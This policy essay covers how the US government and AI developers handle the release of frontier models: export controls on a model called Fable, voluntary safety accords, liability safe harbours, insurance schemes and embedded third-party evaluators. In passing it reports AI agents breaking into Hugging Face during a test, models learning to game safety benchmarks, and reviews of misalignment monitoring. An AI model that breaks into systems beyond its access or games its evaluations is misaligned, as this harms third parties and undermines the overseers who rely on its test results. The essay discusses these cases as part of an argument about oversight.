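The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a strange gap, because a developer can't take the weights back after releasing them. The best open models are less capable than the best closed ones, so the gap may not matter much yet, but it would matter a great deal if a developer published the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos.

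In October, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has been able to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests American models before release. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

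A column in Semafor partly defends the administration. It criticizes the secrecy but argues that the government has little to hide, because nobody has yet worked out how to evaluate these models well. That may be true, and some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the test questions could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish who must submit a model, how long a review can take and how a company can appeal.

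### Does export law reach a chatbot?

The Commerce Department controlled Fable through the Export Administration Regulations, which govern exports of sensitive goods and technology. It used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without public notice or comment.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China but applied to every foreign national, including Canadians and Germans. The letter didn't identify any military-intelligence use that Fable made possible. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

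Export rules apply most clearly to a model's weights. Sending weights abroad is an export, and giving them to a foreign employee in California can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But Fable's users never receive its weights; they send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights alone would therefore have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

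To block users inside the United States, the Commerce Department would have to show that letting someone question a model "releases" its technology. The department's past practice suggests otherwise. In 2016, it explained that potential access to technology is not by itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

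The department's best reply is that rivals can copy a model through distillation, by sending it an enormous number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can often reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. If the possibility of slow, difficult copying doesn't make ordinary software a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot one.

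Rozenshtein suggests that the department could instead treat some of the model's answers, such as instructions for building a cyberattack tool, as controlled technology. This theory matches the danger better. But the letter restricted the whole model, including its help with recipes and tax forms. The department could justify that only if Anthropic's safeguards failed to block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

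Sanctions law is not an easy alternative. The Treasury has used it to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred the president from using it to restrict "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

The export controls on Fable therefore had a weak legal basis, at least as they applied to ordinary users. Anthropic negotiated instead of waiting for a court to rule. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which probably gave the court less reason to decide whether they were lawful. Anthropic's choice makes sense given that it had waited 17 days for its first court order in its case against the Pentagon, about as long as Fable was offline. Doubtful legal authority can still give a government a lot of leverage over a company that loses money every day it waits for a judge.

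### What a lawful licence would need

A permanent licensing system would need authority from Congress. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block mandatory licensing under Executive Order 14409, which cites no law that allows it. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a question of great economic and political importance. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Licensing the sale of frontier models would very likely count as a major question, so an agency couldn't safely base it on a creative reading of export rules.

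A licence might also restrict speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether model weights are speech but recommends designing any licensing system as if they were. This is sensible, because a law without the protections that speech requires might be struck down in its first lawsuit. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, allow a prompt court ruling and carry the burden of proof. In 1999, a federal appeals panel applied this reasoning to export licensing of encryption source code and found it unconstitutional. The court later withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules.

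These protections conflict with the drug approval system. The FDA is strong because companies bear the burden of proof, but if a model's weights or answers are protected speech, the Constitution may require an "FDA for AI" to prove that a release is dangerous.

This problem is greatest for open models, because publishing weights looks more like publishing a book than running a service does. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that recent Supreme Court decisions leave only a narrow path to regulating them. That may be one reason the August framework leaves out open models, although the administration has also promoted them for other reasons.

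A licensing law should also let companies appeal. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally lets a company ask a court to overturn an arbitrary decision. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers, but it has a harder case than a drug company whose application the FDA rejected.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

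On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a set of safety promises at the White House. Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred term for AI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. It is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describe its four parts:

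1. **Controls.** Companies track what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and try to prevent them from hacking into other systems.
2. **Internal monitoring.** Employees with enough authority oversee the controls.
3. **Independent audits.** Outside evaluators examine the company's work.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board reviews progress reports.

The executive order's benchmark measures hacking ability. In their commitment, the companies also promised to watch for models that behave in ways their developers didn't intend. Such behavior can occur inside a company long before a release. During a test in July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

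Trump called the promises "morally binding". The White House announced no way to enforce them and no privilege in return, such as faster reviews, contracts or protection from lawsuits. The companies may have gained indirectly, because Trump opposes federal AI legislation and a public show of responsibility makes it easier for him to argue that none is needed. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start".

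Existing law could make the promises partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include one that advertised independent audits but never had them done. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball notes that Trump left out the FTC.

Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Around the same time, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in. The second and fourth parts of the commitment could help with such failures by giving these employees more authority and a route to the board. They would help more if directors faced consequences for ignoring a warning.

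Londoño, who opposes an approval system for AI, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026). The accord is cheaper and less open to political abuse than a secret review, but it gives a company that would have cut corners on safety before September little new reason to stop.

### Who should be able to stop a release

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made much of the case for government power. Two days before the export controls, he called for mandatory outside testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model that the tests showed to be unacceptably dangerous. Hospitals and power companies may suffer attacks that use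 a model, so relying on the developer's judgement alone is risky even if its managers are careful.

Many who accept this argument still object to what happened in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system", with no agreed threshold for what is too dangerous. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants proportionate remedies and a standard way to evaluate models. For example, the government could have ordered Anthropic to block more hacking requests or limit them to verified security workers, while teachers and accountants kept using Fable.

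The call for published rules is partly a response to the risk of political favoritism. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the hypothetical example of officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. It proposes that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule him. Tech Policy Press adds that officials should use a computing threshold or a secret capability score only to choose which models to examine more closely. They should then consider how the developer plans to release the model, and test it again if later training gives it new abilities.

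Opponents of preclearance doubt that any rules would prevent its misuse. The James Madison Institute warns that a power designed with good intentions will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it, a version of the "chokepoint" argument about insiders. It prefers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier's idea that developers voluntarily share significantly more capable models with CAISI a few weeks before release. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that government limits on releases could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

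The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also argues that export controls work only on physical items that can be tracked, such as a crate with a serial number. This is a good argument about model weights, which a thief can copy in secret, but it is much weaker for a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can shut it off. Anthropic turned Fable off in one evening.

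A larger weakness of voluntary testing is that it gives the government no way to stop a developer from releasing a model after hearing that it poses a serious danger. Rejecting a licensing law would also leave the Commerce Department with the power it used in June, which comes from export rules that officials can apply by private letter. Even people who distrust the government therefore have more reason to support a statute than either the present system or a purely voluntary one.

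Congress has not agreed on a law on releasing AI models. Members have introduced bills such as the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, but House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that consensus was "elusive" and that advances in technology had made the House's earlier proposals outdated. A narrow law might be easier to pass than a full licensing system. It could let an agency pause a release for two weeks if the model failed a test for a few named dangers. To extend the pause, the agency would have to convince a judge.

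## Limits on liability in exchange for safety duties

People harmed by an AI model can sue its developer, whether or not the government approved the release. They usually have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care or sold a defective product. A government can protect developers from such lawsuits by capping damages or offering a safe harbour, which is legal protection for firms that meet stated conditions.

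Even the wealthiest frontier developers have good reason to want legal protection, because richer companies have more to lose in court. A start-up with $50 million can lose at most $50 million before it goes bankrupt, while a developer worth $500 billion could lose 10,000 times as much. No insurer will sell it a policy that large.

### How protection weakens the incentive to take care

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. A safeguard that halves the risk for $20 million a year would prevent $50 million of expected damage, so it would be well worth buying. But the developer compares the cost with what the safeguard would save it in legal damages.

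| Developer | Most it could have to pay | Expected yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Worth $500 billion, no cap | $100 billion | $50 million |
| Worth $20 billion, no cap | $20 billion | $10 million |
| Worth $500 billion, cap of $1 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 million |

If money is all that matters, a developer that could pay for a disaster in full may buy a safeguard that a developer with fewer assets would not. The second developer can't pay for damage beyond its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it much less. This is called the judgment-proof problem, and it means that liability does a poor job of preventing the largest disasters even without a cap. A cap does the most harm when the developer could have paid in full, and a government that grants one should ask for safety duties that replace the lost incentive.

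### The nuclear bargain of 1957

The United States made this kind of trade with the nuclear industry. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 encouraged private investment by limiting what each licensed operator could owe after an accident, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The government originally promised to pay up to $500 million beyond the operator's private insurance. In 1975, Congress began replacing that promise with a pool funded by the industry.

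Victims of an accident at a large reactor would now receive money from up to three sources:

1. **Private insurance.** The operator carries $500 million of cover for each site.
2. **The shared pool.** If claims exceed that amount, the owners of all 95 large reactors contribute, wherever the accident happened. They pay nothing into the pool beforehand.
3. **Congress.** The operator owes nothing above the cap. Congress can approve further payments, but the law doesn't specify where the money would come from.

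The American Nuclear Society puts the first two layers together at about $16.1 billion per accident, which implies a contribution of roughly $164 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that owners would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years. The yearly limit protects owners' finances but could delay compensation for victims.

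No American accident has used up the first layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to the most claims, and insurers paid about $71 million. A worse accident could easily exceed the cap. Japan's government expects compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster to reach about 9 trillion yen, or roughly $60 billion, nearly four times the American cap.

Economists disagree about how much the cap is worth to the industry. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) estimated an implied subsidy of about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules Congress adopted in 1988. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) reworked the calculation and got about $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000. For 95 reactors, the total would be between $57 million and $2.1 billion a year, before adjusting for inflation. The estimates vary so much because they depend on the probability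 of a disaster that has never happened in the United States, and an estimate for AI would be even less certain.

In return for the cap, operators must carry the insurance and join the pool. After an accident that the regulator classes as extraordinary, they also give up some legal defences, which makes it easier for victims to win compensation. But the main safety duties come from the operating licence, which a reactor would need even without a cap. The act therefore did more to guarantee compensation than to make reactors safer.

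### Why reactor owners watch each other

The shared pool gives each owner a financial reason to care about safety at other owners' plants. A company with 20 reactors could owe $494 million a year for an accident at a rival's plant. The statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, requires every large licensee to take part, so a careful operator can't leave the pool to avoid paying for careless ones.

This incentive is probably modest, because a call on the pool is unlikely. If the chance were 1 in 100 each year, the expected cost would be about $1.6 million per reactor a year. After Three Mile Island, owners were less afraid of a call on the pool than of one more bad accident turning the public and regulators against every plant in the country.

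They responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant about every two years. It rates the plants and shares the results privately with the industry's chief executives, who don't like coming last in front of their peers. A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

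INPO can be effective when a regulator backs it. For years it criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the plant did not change enough. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent a harsh assessment to the owner's board, and the company's top two executives soon left. Joseph Rees describes these events in his 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

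A similar pool for AI would make each frontier developer partly responsible for the others' disasters. But American electricity companies in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies and could show each other their methods without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and engineers, so they would be much more reluctant to let a rival's staff inspect their models. An AI version of INPO would therefore need its own inspectors and strict confidentiality rules.

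### California's SB 813

California's SB 813 started as a direct trade of legal protection for safety work. In the version state senators debated in April 2025, the attorney general would choose private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Each body would write its own plan for auditing developers and managing risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If a product was certified when the harm occurred, its developer would have a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct.

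The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 813* (2025), gives the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee also thought the bill would discourage companies from looking for dangers, since a company that knew about one might appear to have caused harm intentionally.

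Trial lawyers made another good argument against the bill. Courts can already treat compliance with a sound safety standard as evidence that a company took care. Immunity would therefore have made the most difference when the certifier's standard was poor.

The senators weakened the protection to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume the developer had taken care unless the plaintiff produced evidence that it hadn't. By January 2026, the bill no longer included the presumption either. The trade association TechNet, which had opposed the bill from the start, now complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

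The bill became law in September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which gives a state agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for approving independent auditors. Developers don't have to hire an auditor, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the scheme as voluntary. If a developer does hire one and is later sued, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. California no longer offers legal immunity in exchange for an audit, but a careful developer may still want one to show to a jury.

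### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, in June 2025. The bill would create a federal safe harbour protecting developers from lawsuits over errors their products make when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use them to serve clients. The Office of Sen. Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* argues that differing state liability rules discourage investment in such tools.

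To qualify, a developer would have to:

- publish a model card describing the product's training data, test results, limits and safeguards
- publish the instructions that shape its behaviour, including hidden prompts and any guiding document used in training, apart from trade secrets unrelated to safety
- tell professionals about the product's known failures and suitable uses
- update all this within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure

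The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. A developer that missed the 30-day deadline would lose the protection only for harm that the missing update caused.

These disclosures would benefit the public as well as professionals. But they only require a developer to describe its product's faults, not to fix them. The standard for model cards is also partly relative, since a developer must be at least as rigorous as its industry peers. If all its peers published vague cards, another vague card might be enough.

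The act would do little about the disasters that most worry AI safety researchers, because it covers AI use by licensed professionals serving clients, not by hackers or terrorists. It was supposed to take effect on 1 December 2025, but PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th)* still lists it in the Senate Commerce Committee.

### Relief from state law

Congress can also offer developers relief from state laws, known as preemption. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use the models.

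In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of property damage. The plan would have to cover safety incidents, the security of model weights and dangers from models used inside the company. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) adds that licensed private auditors would check compliance twice a year.

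These duties go further than most of the voluntary promises developers have made. Yet a company that broke them would still benefit from the ban on state laws, because the ban applies to the whole industry. The draft instead enforces the duties with fines of up to $1 million a day. In the earlier example, a new model brings in $400 million a month, so a developer that released it a month early in breach of its duties would gain far more than the maximum fine of about $30 million.

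Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the draft would turn today's minimum standards into a "federal ceiling". His concern is reasonable, since states have often acted on AI when Congress hasn't. The three-year limit partly addresses it, because developers that wanted the relief renewed would have to show Congress that the federal duties were working.

In July, members of Congress introduced a separate bill containing the draft's audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). By late September, Congress seemed unlikely to act on AI's most serious dangers before the November elections (News From The States, *‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026).

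### Trout's insurance scheme

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against liability for disasters too large for private insurers to cover. Anyone training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join the program and pay a fee for each training run, with higher fees for riskier developers.

Trout thinks the old nuclear scheme got this wrong. Operators paid the government a fee based on a reactor's maximum power output, so running the reactor more carefully didn't lower the fee.

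Under his scheme, a government agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do, and regularly surveyed experts would estimate the probabilities. Suppose the agency puts the damage from an AI-enabled cyberattack at $200 billion, and the experts put a developer's chance of causing one at 1 in 2,000 per training run. The fee would be $100 million. If the developer then spent $30 million on better safeguards and the experts lowered their estimate to 1 in 5,000, the fee for its next run would fall to $40 million. The developer would save $60 million in fees, or $30 million after paying for the safeguards.

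#### Getting honest estimates

Experts might answer such a survey carelessly or dishonestly, so Trout would pay them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. In the original version, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, an answer earns

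score = ln(actual share of answers ÷ predicted share)

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. If 30% of experts say the risk is above 1 in 1,000 and the average prediction was 20%, that answer scores ln(1.5), or about 0.41. An answer that 50% give when people expected 60% scores about −0.18. Experts also earn money for accurate predictions.

The method assumes that people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do. An expert who privately thinks the risk is high will therefore expect others to underestimate how many experts share that view, and so will expect an honest answer to score well. This works only if the expert believes most of the others are answering honestly too.

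Developers would also take part because they know the most about their own models, but they'd have a reason to understate the risk. Trout suggests excluding a developer's answers from the calculation of its own fee, making sure that most respondents are independent, and fining anyone who colludes.

#### Where the scheme is weak

Leaving out a developer's own answers doesn't stop it from exaggerating its rivals' risks to raise their fees. Trout's sample question also covers only the likelihood of a disaster from a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If the survey included nothing else, two developers that used the same amount of computing power would pay the same fee however careful they were, which is the fault he finds in the nuclear scheme. The experts would need to see and assess each developer's safeguards separately.

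Their estimates could also be badly wrong. If the true risk in the example were ten times higher, the first fee should have been $1 billion. Unlike private insurers, who learn from thousands of accidents, the experts would have almost none to learn from. Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing.

Trout recognises that insurance would be worthless in a disaster that killed everyone. For that risk, the fee would simply act as a tax. The tax could still be useful because developers would pay it before anything went wrong, while they still had money. He would spend part of the revenue on safety research, adding more public money to projects that several developers fund. Under the formula he recommends, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would get no public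 money.

### Making protection depend on compliance

The main objection to trading legal protection for safety duties is that developers may get the protection immediately, while the duties may be weak or arrive years later. The nuclear industry got its liability cap in 1957 but didn't set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), its safety body, until 22 years later, after a serious accident. Congress originally meant to offer the cap to new reactors for only ten years, but it kept renewing the law and in 2024 extended it to 2065.

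Lawmakers can reduce this problem by making a developer prove, each time someone sues, that it was meeting its safety duties when the harm occurred. A developer that had let its testing lapse would lose its protection in that lawsuit. One advantage over cancelling a contract or licence is that a judge decides whether the protection applies, so officials who depend on the developer don't have to punish it. The victim's lawyers also have a strong reason to search the developer's records for breaches of its duties.

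A developer that has to defend its safety record at every trial gets less from the bargain, and may decide the duties aren't worth accepting. A reasonable compromise would be a presumption, like the one California dropped, that developers that pass regular audits have taken reasonable care, as long as plaintiffs could still overcome it with evidence. The law should delay this protection until the audit standards exist, which in California could take until 2028.

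Even well-written conditions would have little effect on a developer facing a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway. For disasters of that size, a government needs duties that apply before anyone gets hurt, such as pre-release tests or Trout's fees.

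## Checking that firms keep their promises

A government can reward or punish a developer for its safety work only if someone can check whether the developer did it. Vague promises make this hard. In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the Biden White House that specialists would attack their new models before release to look for dangers such as help with weapons or hacking. The promise covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Read literally, it did not cover the release of the world's second-best model. Eight more companies signed that September under wording that covered any model stronger than the company's own best one, and Apple joined in 2024.

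### Turning a pledge into a duty

To attach the pledge "test models for dangerous capabilities before release" to a data-centre lease or a contract, a government would have to settle at least six points.

| Point to settle | A possible term |
|---|---|
| Model | Any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any later version that is clearly more capable |
| Test | Can the model, with its safeguards off, break into a copy of a company network, or help biology students with a harmless task that resembles weapons work? |
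| Evidence | Logs of every test run, with a record of the exact version tested |
| Deadline | Before staff outside the research team start using the model, and again 30 days before release |
| Examiner | A body that the government chooses, with the right to repeat the tests |
| Consequence | The developer gets no further payment or computing time until the examiner has the results, and can't release a model that fails until it passes a new test |

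A developer in a hurry will probably interpret any gap in these terms in its own favour. If it must hand over only a final score, for example, it can run a test ten times and report the most reassuring result, so the examiner needs all the logs. The early deadline matters because some dangers appear long before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught problems like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

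An official can check whether a company ran a test using little more than dates and logs, but deciding which result should stop a release takes much more judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about audits before there are many standards to audit against. She notes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that a model may do well on a safety benchmark because it learned during training to game it. A government could start with hacking and weapons tests, where success and failure are easier to define. For other dangers, it could require only that developers disclose what they found.

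### What promises achieved without a privilege

The White House attached no privilege to the 2023 commitments and set up no way to monitor them. Wang and colleagues tried to work out how well the 16 companies had kept them. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

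The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average score of 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies imply 17%.) Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for catching insider threats. The next weakest area, at 34%, was rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered every danger named in the commitments. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they would presumably have done anyway to attract customers.

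Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them passed by default because they made no models that generate either.

Scoring companies on public documents also gives no credit for excellent defences against hackers if they are secret, but gives credit for a good published policy that the company ignores. The study can't show what the companies would have done without signing. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average and the next eight 45%, but the first group may have been more careful to begin with. The independent audits promised in the Joint Commitment of September 2026 could answer some of these questions if the auditors see more than the public does.

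### When defence contractors graded themselves

The American defence industry has a longer record of companies certifying their own compliance. Since the end of 2017, contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified military information have had to meet 110 cybersecurity requirements. At first, a company in effect declared its compliance by signing the contract. In 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general examined a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently take basic precautions, such as enforcing strong passwords.

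From late 2020, contractors had to score themselves and file the result with the Pentagon. Scores range from −203 to 110, and a company loses one, three or five points for most requirements it doesn't meet. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors, 87% reported a score below 70. CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells compliance services and so stood to benefit from a finding of low scores. The rules let contractors file a plan for closing their gaps, so a low score was not always a breach.

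A false score was more serious. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. MORSECORP did not correct its filing until June 2023, three months after the government sent it a subpoena, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

A whistleblower had started that case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that deceived it to get paid. Employees who expose the deception can receive a share of the money, which gives them a strong reason to come forward. Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit by its former head of cybersecurity. Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in 2024 after a similar complaint.

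The Pentagon eventually decided it needed outside inspectors as well. It began writing its new scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, into contracts on 10 November 2025. During the first year, most contractors could still assess themselves, though a senior official at each company had to affirm the result. Under the rule's timetable, outside certification became the normal requirement for contractors with more sensitive information on 10 November 2026, only a few weeks ago. The scheme is due to apply in full from November 2028.

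The Pentagon expected about 35% of the affected contractors, or more than 76,000 companies, to need an outside assessment. It estimated that this would cost a small company about $105,000 per three-year cycle, compared with $37,000 for a self-assessment. These figures exclude the cost of the security measures, which contractors already had to pay for. Assessors may also be scarce. The scheme started with fewer than 100 authorised assessment firms, so each would have to complete more than 250 assessments a year unless more were authorised.

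Outside certification became normal almost nine years after the original deadline, which is far too slow for AI models that become outdated within about a year. A government that wants outside checks on AI developers should have the examiners ready before it grants the privilege. Its task is also harder than the Pentagon's was, because AI examiners have no agreed list like the 110 items that cybersecurity assessors check.

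### Who should examine AI developers

A government institute has access to classified knowledge about weapons and hacking, and it doesn't depend on fees from the developers it tests. But the American and British institutes have mostly tested models by invitation. The American institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, but *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) noted that the full text was secret and that the announcement mentioned no consequence for ignoring a bad result. Haven also doubted that the institute could easily hire enough experts, because leading AI researchers can earn nearly $1 million a year at private companies.

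Private auditors can expand faster, but they may go easy on a customer who can hire somebody else next year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment that tested this with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Under this arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

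The economists assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories reduced their pollution. The Pentagon's scheme lets contractors choose and pay their own assessors, although it accredits the assessors and has rules on conflicts of interest. For AI, a government could collect a fee from every developer that accepts a privilege and assign the auditors itself.

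A third option is to place outside evaluators inside the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that several outside groups, including the American and British institutes, had tested early versions of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for launch. An embedded evaluator can also look at how the company trains and supervises its models. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and others in the field call for evaluators who control what they write, have no other significant business with the company and receive no payment that depends on their findings.

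#### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. In its May review of a section on whether AI could automate research, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this partly on evidence that had appeared after the model's release. It judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

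In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's case that harmful behaviour its developers didn't intend was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because its safeguards or training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a kind of problem that a study of published documents would miss.

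The three reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, without the wider access the company announced that month. Anthropic could also have blocked or cut the review, but it did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

Apollo Research proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's own safety claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes this easier by dividing its argument into numbered claims. But one of these is that a severe, hidden and pervasive form of misalignment is "very unlikely", and an evaluator can seldom prove a claim like that wrong. Governments should ask for narrower claims too, such as claims about the share of planted attacks that a company's monitoring system catches.

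### What evaluators can see and publish

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had made a similar promise, and the following month its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the groups that would examine its models. Two of the groups published their terms: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

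| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected safety tests |
| What the company can remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model design | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
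| What the evaluator can disclose about it | Whether the removal was justified | How it affects the conclusions | Whether it significantly affected the conclusions |

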